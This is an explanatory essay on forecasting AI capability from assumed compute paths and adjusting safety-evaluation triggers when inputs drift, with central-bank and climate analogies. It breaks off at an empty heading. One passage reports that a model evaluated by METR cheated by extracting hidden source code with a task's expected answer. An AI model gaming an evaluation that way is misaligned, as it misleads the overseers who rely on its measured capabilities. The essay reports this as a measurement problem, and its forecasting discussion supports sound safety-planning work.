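# Forecasting AI capabilities from an assumed input path, and adjusting decision triggers when the input drifts

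## What a conditional forecast promises, and what a trigger needs from it

A conditional forecast is one that holds only if a stated input follows a stated path. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are often conditional. For example, a researcher might assume that the computing power behind the largest AI systems will keep growing fourfold a year, and work out from that what the systems will be able to do in two years. Companies and governments use such forecasts to decide when to run a safety evaluation, when to have a safeguard ready, or when a legal duty starts to apply. To do so, they set a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that starts the action when it is met.

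Inputs can drift from their assumed paths, and forecasting models have their own errors, so a trigger that was sensible when it was set can turn out to be too early or too late. Central banks and climate scientists have faced this problem for decades and have scored their conditional forecasts against what happened. AI forecasters have a shorter record, and their inputs are harder to measure.

### Right about the mechanism, wrong about the date

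Climate scientists distinguish predictions from projections. The 2018 glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve. A projection gives the climate's response to an emissions scenario, so it depends on assumptions about society and technology that may not come true. A modeller can have the physics right and still get the temperature wrong because people burned more coal than the scenario assumed. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared models from 1970 to 2007 with observations in two ways, first by warming over time and then by warming relative to the change in external forcing, which is the effect of outside influences on temperature, such as greenhouse gases. The second comparison accounts for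 wrong assumptions about forcing, so that they don't count against a model's physics.

An unconditional forecast gives the outcome the forecaster expects from the available information, without assuming any condition. Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, explain the difference with a bus driver whose passenger asks how long the trip will take. She replies that it takes 48 hours on average at 60 miles an hour, and 40 hours at 80, allowing for a one percent chance of a collision. Both answers may be accurate, but the passenger still cannot tell when he will arrive because she has not said how fast she plans to drive. An unconditional answer would be that the trip usually takes 45 hours.

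Whoever sets a trigger does not control the inputs, and a dangerous capability arrives on some date whatever path a forecast assumed. The forecast behind a trigger should therefore assume a path that somebody believes, which a conditional forecast need not do. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) warns that the Bank's projections may differ from the outcome its rate-setters think most likely, because the paths the projections take as given, many of them from market prices, need not match the rate-setters' own views.

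The "if" becomes useful once the input moves. Faust and Leeper show, in a simple linear model, that two conditional forecasts of the same outcome differ only by the gap between the two assumed paths, multiplied by a coefficient for how strongly the outcome responds. Anyone who knows the coefficient can turn one forecast into the other. A passenger who has only "45 hours" must ask again when the bus slows down; one who knows how travel time depends on speed can work out the new arrival time himself. So a trigger needs a forecast on the most likely path, with the path and the coefficient stated beside it. (Faust and Leeper would call a forecast on a best-guess path unconditional, and keep the other word for paths that run deliberately against expectation. The wider usage suits AI better, where a best guess about inputs can be stale within a year.)

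*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies one model of AI progress to two paths for OpenAI's computing power. If that power keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, AI systems that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrive in 2029. If it follows OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow towards the end of the decade, they arrive in 2033. Both dates also assume no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms ever faster without needing more computing power.

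An older forecast shows that a predicted date can be wrong even when most of the reasoning behind it is right. In her 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how fast the AI industry was gaining computing power and how much human-level AI would need, then divided the second by the first to get an arrival date. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds the premises impressively accurate but the date about twenty years too late, though that judgment relies on a guess about when such AI will arrive. On one reading, the error came from a single parameter, the assumed pace of improvement in algorithms.

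### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and time horizon

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the compute used to produce a model, as opposed to running it for users. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the other inputs to progress are algorithms and data.

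Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. Researchers measure it by holding a result fixed and tracking how much less compute it takes each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful product. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, tries to include post-training and guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

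Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer learns to get last year's result with a third of the compute, the same training compute now gives it three times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This figure is rounded down from 11.25, the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms.

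Factors like these multiply, so forecasters take logarithms and count in doublings, which can be added. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithmic efficiency, or 1 to 2.6 doublings. Adding the two gives 3.3 to 4.9 doublings of effective compute a year. Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space.

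The multiplication is a simplification, possibly a serious one, because it treats algorithmic efficiency as an input that would grow at its own pace even if training compute stood still. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on that assumption. In its estimates, which extrapolate from small experiments, two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale), and the benefit of both grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If so, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from rising compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training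 compute to exploit them, so capability stops growing when compute does. The paper adds that developers who faced a long shortage of compute might instead invent algorithms suited to small runs. Nobody has yet observed such a shortage at the frontier, so a forecaster who uses a single growth rate for effective compute is assuming that its two parts will keep growing roughly as they have.

Capability also needs a unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person, not the model, would need. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on the large majority, and ran each model about eight times on each task. For each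 model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length and took the length at which the curve crosses 50% as its horizon. By this measure, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The response coefficient, which economists call an elasticity, is the number of doublings of the outcome for each doubling of the input. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because within each family the algorithms stay nearly the same while the compute varies. Their estimate was 0.454, which means that doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, or a little under half a doubling. They acknowledge that two families are a thin basis for the estimate.

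### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical developer and made-up round numbers. The developer has decided that a safeguard must be ready before its models reach a 160-hour time horizon at 50% success, which is close to a month of full-time human work. The safeguard takes 9 months to build. The developer's models now have a 10-hour horizon. It assumes that effective compute will double 4 times a year, a sixteenfold increase, and that the response coefficient is 0.5.

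The horizon then gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 doublings a year, or one every 6 months. After t months it stands at

10 hours × 2^(t/6).

Going from 10 hours to 160 takes 4 doublings, which at 6 months each puts the date in month 24.

| Month | Effective compute (today = 1) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 20 hours |
| 12 | 16 | 40 hours |
| 15 | 32 | about 57 hours |
| 18 | 64 | 80 hours |
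| 24 | 256 | 160 hours |

A coefficient of 0.5 means that the horizon grows with the square root of effective compute, so a sixteenfold longer horizon requires 256 times as much effective compute.

### Why a lead time calls for a forecast

The developer has to forecast because of the 9-month lead time, which is the time the action needs before it takes effect. If the developer could build the safeguard overnight, it could test its models often and act on the day one of them reached 160 hours. Starting 9 months of work on that day would be too late, because on the assumed path the horizon would go through another one and a half doublings, to about 450 hours, before the safeguard was ready.

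The latest safe start is month 15, which is the forecast date (month 24) minus the lead time (9 months). At that point the models are at about 57 hours. They do not have the dangerous capability yet, so no test can reveal it, and only a forecast gives the developer a reason to begin.

The developer can't get round this by starting work whenever a test shows a 57-hour horizon, because that figure comes from the forecast. It is one and a half doublings below 160 hours, which leaves nine months only if the horizon keeps doubling every six. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 57 to 160 hours in six months and the safeguard is three months late. Starting at once would remove the need to forecast, but the developer would be paying now for every safeguard it might ever want, and designing each against models whose weaknesses nobody has seen.

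### Where the error comes from

Effective compute may not follow the assumed path. If it grows by 3 doublings a year instead of 4, the horizon gains only 1.5 doublings a year and reaches 160 hours in month 32. That is eight months later than the developer forecast, even though the developer was right about how the horizon depends on compute.

The model that links input to outcome may also be wrong. If compute stays exactly on its path but the coefficient is Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454 instead of 0.5, the date slips modestly, to about month 26. A coefficient that changes along the way would cause a larger error, and Whitfill and colleagues found some evidence that theirs shrinks as compute grows.

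Measurement error also moves the date. Suppose the true horizon today is 14 hours but the developer's tests have put it at 10. The models are then half a doubling further along than anyone thinks, and the date comes forward three months, to month 21. Kwa and colleagues report wide error bars on the horizon of any single model. They have more confidence in the slope of the trend, since a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's result at once, but the developer's date depends on the level as well as the slope. The choice of success rate matters even more. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so if the developer had meant 160 hours at 80%, the same growth rate would put the date a year or more later. The input is hard to measure as well. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the growth in capability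 that growth in compute doesn't account for, and that estimate includes any error in measuring capability or compute.

The Bank of England sorts its forecast errors in much the same way, into wrong conditioning paths, revised data and mis-specified models, with a fourth category for unforeseeable new shocks. To isolate the input error, a forecaster reruns the old forecast with the input that actually occurred. The part of the miss that disappears is input error. The rest is called model error, although it also includes measurement error and unforeseen shocks until someone separates them.

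Errors can also cancel. If effective compute grows 3 doublings a year and the true coefficient is two thirds, the horizon still doubles every six months and the models reach 160 hours in month 24, as forecast. The developer would have started on time by luck, and its next forecast would still use the wrong growth rate and the wrong coefficient.

### The order of the work

The developer first chooses the input path, here 4 doublings of effective compute a year, and records its units and starting date so that others can tell whether the input has left it. It forecasts the outcome on that path and gets month 24. It then sets the trigger, which in the simplest version is a date to start building, here month 15. After that it watches the input, which can give an earlier warning than the horizon does, since a developer plans and pays for compute well before it has a trained model to test. As results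 come in, it scores the forecast in the two ways that Caspi and Ginker (2026) describe in *What Drives the Scenario?*. Scoring with the values that the inputs turned out to have tests the model, while scoring with the path assumed at the time tests the forecast that people had to act on. The developer uses both scores to revise the trigger, before month 15 if it can, because after that a correction to an earlier date can't recover the lost time.

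## Choosing the input path and measuring the input

A central bank that forecasts inflation has to assume a path for its own interest rate, because the rate affects inflation and the bank will keep changing it during the forecast period. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2009) lists three options. The bank can assume that the rate stays at its latest level, follows the path that financial markets expect, or follows a path chosen by the bank's own rate-setting committee. AI forecasters face a similar choice about compute.

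### Three paths for an interest rate

Most central banks began by assuming a constant interest rate in their forecasts. This was simple and revealed nothing about the committee's intentions, but it became awkward in 2004–06, when many banks planned to raise rates step by step. A bank contradicts itself if it tells the public to expect higher rates and then publishes a forecast in which they stay flat. Several banks moved to the market path, which analysts work out from the prices of bonds or interbank loans of different lengths. Others published their own path. *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) traces these changes bank by bank. New Zealand had used its own path since 1997, and Norway followed in 2005. Sweden tried the market path for about a year before switching to its own in 2007, while Switzerland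 stayed with a constant rate.

Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's committee, compared the options in a 2005 draft of his paper. He argued that committees already find it hard to agree on one interest rate and would find it much harder to agree on a two-year path. The public might also take a published path as a promise and accuse the bank of breaking it when circumstances changed. The market path avoids both problems, but it is circular, since traders try to guess what the bank will do and the bank then bases its decision on their guess. Goodhart also saw an advantage in the constant rate. If inflation misses its target in a forecast with flat rates, the committee can't rely on later rate changes to fix the problem, so it has to act now.

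Goodhart then checked how well the market path had predicted British interest rates between 1992 and 2004. The path implied by government bonds had smaller errors than an assumption of no change up to about a year ahead, and larger errors beyond that. A path derived from interbank loans did worse at every horizon, probably because those loans carry a risk premium that he had not removed. Traders had also missed a gentle downward trend in rates over the period. He suggested a hybrid that follows the market for two or three quarters, where its forecasts had shown some skill, and then switches to a constant rate or a simple rule for how the bank reacts to the economy.

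Market paths have not obviously improved since. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compares them with the rates the Bank of England later set. In 2010–11, traders expected increases that did not come, and in the most recent years they kept expecting looser policy than the Bank delivered. Coroneo would rather condition forecasts on the likely policy path. If policymakers do not want to reveal what they expect, she suggests having the bank's staff produce the forecast, using a path from their own models.

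Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found hardly any sign that the choice of path affects forecast accuracy, although all this suggests it should matter a good deal. They used the Bank of England and the central bank of Brazil because both had published forecasts based on a constant rate alongside forecasts based on the market path. Neither bank had published forecasts based on its own expected path, so for Britain they constructed a stand-in from the jumps in market rates after each of the Bank's decisions. The interest-rate paths ranked roughly as theory predicts, with the bank's own path the most accurate and the constant rate the least. But almost none of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, whether for interest rates, inflation or economic growth.

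That result is less reassuring for an AI forecaster than it looks. The tests use little more than a decade of quarterly forecasts, so they could easily miss a moderate difference. Faust and Leeper also point out that two plausible interest-rate paths usually lie close together and have little time to affect the economy within the forecast period, so other errors outweigh the difference between them. Compute grows by multiples, so its plausible paths can lie much further apart. In the invented example, one fewer doubling a year made a difference of eight months, nearly the whole lead time.

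### Recovering what the forecaster expects

A reader who knows the response coefficient can convert a bank's forecast from one interest-rate path to another. But to work out what the bank really expects, the reader must also know which path the bank expects, and the forecast does not show this.

Faust and Leeper show why with a small model. Their central bank has private information about real inflationary pressure and about errors in the inflation statistics. Both raise measured inflation, so a reader can learn only their sum from a conditional forecast. The bank responds differently to each, so a reader who knows only the sum can't work out how it will set the interest rate. The problem remains in their more general version of the model. If the bank publishes conditional forecasts of inflation and output, the reader has two equations for each quarter and three unknowns: inflation, output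 and the interest rate that the bank expects.

Even the conversion between paths may fail in practice. The Bank of England published two forecasts in each report, based on different interest-rate paths. Faust and Leeper divided the difference between the forecasts by the difference between the paths to get the implied response coefficients. These varied widely from one report to the next and often changed sign. The Bank's forecasters relied partly on judgment, which does not keep two forecasts consistent as a formula would. *The MPC's forecast and the yield curve*, a speech from the Bank, also cautions that many assumptions besides interest rates can change from quarter to quarter, so anything a reader infers about the committee's view of interest rates is highly conditional.

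*Evaluating the Conditionality of Judgmental Forecasts* (2019), a Federal Reserve paper, is more encouraging. It tests whether forecasters who revise their interest-rate projection also revise the rest of the forecast by the right amount. It finds no strong evidence of systematic bias in forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff or in two surveys of private forecasters. AI forecasters could apply the same test to themselves. When they lower their estimate of compute growth, the forecast date should move by as much as their stated response coefficient implies. If it doesn't, either they are using a different coefficient or they have changed something else without recording it.

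### The same choice for AI

For compute, the counterpart of a constant interest rate is a constant growth rate, which the forecaster gets by extending the growth of the past several years. Anyone can check the calculation without inside information. The weakness, which also troubled the central banks in 2004, is that a forecaster may extend the trend while knowing of a reason it will bend, such as a shortage of electricity or a limit to what investors will pay. If the likeliest departure is a slowdown, a trigger set on the unbroken trend will come early, and the developer will have its safeguard ready sooner than it needs to. As with Goodhart's argument about discipline, this is a precautionary reason to use the trend when setting the trigger, and the forecaster should keep it separate from the question of what is likely to happen.

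Published company plans take the place of the market path, as in Whitfill and colleagues' slower scenario. Plans contain information that a trend lacks, since a company knows what it has ordered and what it can pay for. But a trader loses money by misjudging interest rates, whereas a company may attract investors by announcing too large a data centre. Using the plans is also circular, because companies decide how much compute to buy partly on the basis of how capable they expect AI to become. A forecast of capability based on those plans therefore includes some of the companies' own optimism.

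The forecaster's own estimate can combine the trend, the plans and other evidence, such as chip production and construction schedules. It is the natural choice for a trigger, which should be based on the most likely path, but it is also the hardest option for an outsider to check. A developer that publishes its own expected compute also gives information to competitors and, like a central bank that publishes forecasts, risks being accused of going back on its word. A developer's plan is outside evidence of uncertain reliability for a regulator, but for the developer it is its own expected path.

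Goodhart's hybrid suits compute fairly well. Chips on order and buildings under construction largely determine how much compute a developer will have next year, but matter much less for how much it will have in five years. A forecaster could therefore use known projects as far ahead as they extend, then switch to a long-run historical growth rate. Choosing when to switch requires data, and AI forecasters have not yet collected a record of past company plans and outcomes comparable to the one Goodhart used.

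### Observing a path and imposing one

An assumed path can leave out why the input follows it, which matters more than whether the path is accurate. Economists noticed this problem in forecasts made with vector autoregressions, which are sets of equations that predict each of several variables, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from the recent values of all of them. The equations never fit perfectly, and economists attribute the errors to shocks, which are events that the past values did not predict.

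To make a conditional forecast, an economist fixes the future path of one variable and predicts the others. Many combinations of future shocks could produce that path. The standard method selects the most likely combination, which under the usual assumptions is the one with the smallest sum of squared shocks. *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models* (Waggoner and Zha, 1998) shows how to compute error bands for such forecasts. It distinguishes hard conditions, which fix the variable at exact values, from soft conditions, which only keep it within a range. It also shows that forecasters can condition on a variable's path without a theory of what caused it. Conditioning on a particular shock does require such a theory, and different theories give different forecasts.

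Specifying what causes the input's path, and not only the path itself, can reverse a forecast. In *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018) forecast the American economy if the Federal Reserve cuts its interest rate to 1% and keeps it there for two years. Output and inflation came out lower than in the unconditional forecast when they fixed only the path of the rate, but higher when they required that shocks to monetary policy drive the rate down. The Federal Reserve usually keeps rates low because the economy is weak, so low rates alone suggest weakness. If it cuts rates for some other reason, the cut stimulates the economy.

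The second exercise, a structural scenario, combines a path for some variable with a statement of which shocks may depart from their normal behaviour to produce that path. The economist imposes the path through a chosen cause, rather than observing the path and inferring its cause from past correlations.

Oil is an input that can run short. In *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026) forecast 37 American economic variables from an assumed path for the oil price after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. When they left the cause of the high price open, their method attributed it partly to an oil shock and partly to booming demand. When they attributed the same price entirely to a supply disruption, the forecast showed higher inflation and slower growth.

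Compute could behave in a similar way. The invented developer's effective compute doubles 4 times a year. Suppose that 2 of those doublings come from training compute and 2 from algorithmic efficiency, and that the growth of training compute falls to 1 doubling a year, starting today. If chips have become scarce, the developer still has its customers, money and researchers, and it has a strong incentive to get more out of each chip, so algorithmic efficiency might keep doubling twice a year. If demand for AI has fallen instead, the developer will probably cut its research budget along with its chip orders, and algorithmic progress will slow too.

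To put numbers on this, let *s* be the shortfall in yearly doublings caused by chip supply and *d* the shortfall caused by demand, so that

*s* + *d* = 1.

This example assumes that a compute shortfall caused by weak demand reduces algorithmic progress by the same number of doublings, and that one caused by limited supply doesn't affect algorithmic progress. A forecaster who sees only the total compute shortfall, and who considers the two causes equally variable, attributes half of it to supply (*s*) and half to demand (*d*), because an even split minimises *s*² + *d*².

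| Assumed cause | Training compute, doublings a year | Algorithmic efficiency, doublings a year | Effective compute, doublings a year | 160-hour horizon | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | 1 | 2 | 3 | month 32 | month 23 |
| Cause left open | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | about month 38 | about month 29 |
| Weak demand | 1 | 1 | 2 | month 48 | month 39 |

The same path for training compute thus leads to dates sixteen months apart. The forecast that leaves the cause open is a reasonable average, but it is wrong if either cause acts alone. If chips were the problem, a developer relying on that forecast would start its safeguard six months late.

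The assumption about scarce chips may not hold. Researchers need compute for experiments, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much past algorithmic progress produced gains only at larger scale. If so, a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress, and the forecast date under scarce chips would move closer to the one under weak demand. The effect of weak demand is also uncertain, because when fewer customers use a developer's models, some chips become free for research, at least until the developer stops paying for them.

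Historical data can't determine how much weight to give each possible cause of the shortfall either. A vector autoregression uses many past fluctuations to estimate how often each cause was at work, then divides the shortfall accordingly. Frontier training compute has mostly gone up, so there are few slowdowns to learn from, and an AI forecaster has to choose a cause openly and defend the choice. The response coefficient needs the same care, because a coefficient fitted to successive frontier models would attribute to compute any improvement in algorithms that happened at the same time, unless the forecaster measured that improvement separately. Whitfill and colleagues' comparisons within model families come close to showing the effect of deliberately changing training compute.

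Antolin-Diaz and colleagues check extreme scenarios by measuring how far the required shocks depart from their normal distribution. The further they depart, the less a model estimated in ordinary times can be trusted. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer, for example, needed an initial shock of about six standard deviations to explain the oil price by supply alone. A forecast of AI under a sudden halt in chip supply would be similarly hard to trust, because the data don't show how researchers would respond.

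### Counting training compute

Developers can count the compute in their own training runs from their records, but outsiders have to estimate it. One common method, if they know the size of the model and of its training data, is to use the rule of thumb that a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text) it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

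The other way is to estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer's run lasts 100 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that peak speed. The total is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider may know the number of chips and little else. If the run could have lasted from 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% of peak speed, the estimate ranges from about 0.8 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a factor of three.

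Both methods often lack the data they need for closed models, which outsiders cannot download and inspect. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in 2023, and such secrecy has since become common at the frontier. Outside estimates for many closed models of 2026 therefore rest on guesses about several quantities, and some models have no usable estimate. Outsiders know least about the newest and largest systems, which are the ones a trigger most depends on. Researchers can infer missing compute figures from a model's test results, but a forecaster should not then use those figures to predict capability, because they were derived from capability.

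Errors in growth affect a forecast date more than errors in level. If outsiders underestimate the compute of every training run by half, they will still get the growth rate right. They will get it wrong if the error changes between runs. Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year, but outsiders overestimate the earlier run by 40% and underestimate the later one by a similar factor. They will measure growth of about twofold, which is 1 doubling instead of 2. That looks like the slowdown in the table, even though neither chips nor demand has changed.

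### From 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains are further apart. Ho and colleagues' result amounts to a gain of nearly threefold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimates about sixtyfold, but only about sixteenfold when he summarises the same data with a median. The range from threefold to sixtyfold is equivalent to 1.6 to 5.9 doublings a year.

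A large part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues judged an older set of models by how well they predict text. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and judged them by an index of benchmark results, which post-training can raise considerably. He also measured catch-up, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had. Catching up can be easier than going first because a later developer can copy methods that worked and train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may also have tuned the model to the kind of question in the benchmarks.

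Which estimate is relevant depends on the trigger's purpose. The forecaster needs the catch-up estimate to predict how soon smaller developers will be able to reproduce an existing capability, but it will probably overstate how quickly a leading developer will reach a capability that no model has yet.

A forecaster also has to avoid combining an efficiency estimate from one source with a response coefficient from another. In the invented example, the time horizon doubles twice a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute gains about 3.6 doublings a year, so the coefficient must be about 0.56. If efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, effective compute gains about 7.9 doublings, so the coefficient must be about 0.25. Both pairs give a forecast of month 24 as long as training compute stays on its path. Combining the sixtyfold estimate with the coefficient of 0.5 would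 give month 12.

Matched pairs of efficiency growth and coefficient still give different forecasts once the input drifts. If training compute grows by one fewer doubling a year while algorithmic efficiency keeps its pace, the forecast date slips from month 24 to month 33 with threefold efficiency growth and a coefficient of 0.56. With sixtyfold growth and a coefficient of 0.25, it slips only to about month 27, because training compute then accounts for a much smaller part of progress. Since both pairs reproduce the same past trend, the forecaster cannot use that trend to tell which pair is right.

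### Where the compute goes

Training compute used to be a fair summary of what a developer put into a model, because most of it went into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now devote more of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use large amounts of compute for experiments and for running finished models (inference). Epoch AI estimated that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to research, and that only a minority of this research compute went into the final training runs of released models.

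These uses affect capability in different ways. Experiments improve the algorithms that later models will use, so some of the gains a forecaster records as algorithmic efficiency come from compute used for experiments. Extra inference lets an existing model reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem, which can improve its results without further training.

Tracking a single measure of input can be misleading. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have found that it could gain more by applying reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pre-training a larger one. Anyone who tracked only the training compute of OpenAI's newest model would have recorded a fall in the input and might have postponed a trigger, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

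Total compute, which outsiders can estimate from spending, chip purchases or electricity use, avoids that error but hides changes in how the compute is divided among uses. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share that goes to final training runs falls from 40% to 20%. Its training compute then only doubles. Growth in training compute has again dropped from 2 doublings a year to 1, but this time because the developer moved compute to a use it considers more productive, not because chips were scarce or demand was weak. Capability growth may therefore not slow down.

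A developer can handle this by recording compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference separately, along with the total. It should then base its forecast on a path for the same quantity it used to estimate the response coefficient. If the coefficient came from models that differed mainly in pre-training, as Whitfill and colleagues' did, applying it to a path for total compute assumes that extra compute has the same effect wherever the developer uses it.

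## Turning the path into a capability forecast

The simplest capability forecast uses no input path. It extends the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the horizon (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They calculate that if this trend continues, AI systems will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But the calculation leaves out compute, so a developer can't use it to predict what happens if the growth of compute halves. To predict that, a forecaster needs a model that connects the horizon to compute and has to know what the horizon measures.

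### The time horizon as a forecasting target

METR's formula for a model's chance of completing a task is

P(success) = σ( *b* × (log *h* − log *t*) ),

where *t* is the time that skilled people took on the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The S-shaped function σ equals one half at zero, so a model has an even chance on a task exactly as long as its horizon.

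Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. The horizon covers a much wider range, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), which is nearly twelve doublings. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon, so a forecaster can require higher reliability without needing a new growth rate.

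The growth rate depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug fixes from public software projects, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. They suspect the time estimates in SWE-bench are too low for its easier problems. They also scored their own tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty or a changing environment that make real work harder than a test. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

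A horizon also depends on whose working time it is measured in. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If the invented developer measured its models' current 10 hours by contractors' times but meant 160 hours of work by its own engineers, the models would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, and the forecast date would be 14 to 25 months later. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) adds that using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%, which would bring the developer's date forward by two months. METR also warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

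Measured time horizons are shorter on work inside AI companies than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on those tasks would then be roughly two or three hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. The gap in level is plausible because benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can mark. It is harder to tell from a few months of estimates whether growth is also slower.

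In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting the hidden source code that contained a task's expected answer. Later that year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A developer that sets a trigger on a 160-hour horizon should therefore write down the tasks, the human reference group, the success rate and the rule for handling cheating, so that a change in method isn't mistaken for a change in capability.

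### From compute to the horizon

Whitfill and colleagues connect the horizon to compute in two steps. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*:

*Y* = F(*A* × *C*).

They assume nothing about the function F except that it is smooth. Write *g* for a growth rate in doublings a year and ε for the response coefficient. Then

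*g*(*Y*) = ε × ( *g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*) ).

In the invented example, this gives 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2 doublings a year.

The second step explains where algorithmic efficiency comes from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ says how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments push it up, and the efficiency already achieved pulls it down. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires

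*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*).

If researchers stopped adding compute to their experiments, efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

The last assumption is that training and experiments keep fixed shares of the developer's research compute *R*, which is their sum. All three then grow at the same rate, and combining the two steps gives the main equation:

*g*(*Y*) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *g*(*R*).

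The growth rate of the horizon is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of research compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of the better algorithms that larger experiments produce.

The multiple is constant only if ε is constant, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from history. Research compute and the horizon have both grown at steady rates, so the ratio between those rates has also been steady. If ε is constant, F is a power law in which the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power ε, as in the invented example.

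The model has two response coefficients. The 0.454 from Llama and Qwen applies to effective compute. The coefficient for research compute is larger, because more research compute also improves the algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β, which gives a coefficient of 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. This fits their observation that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizon have grown at nearly the same rate. Applying 0.454 to a path for research compute would roughly double the forecast time to any milestone.

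### Halving the growth of compute

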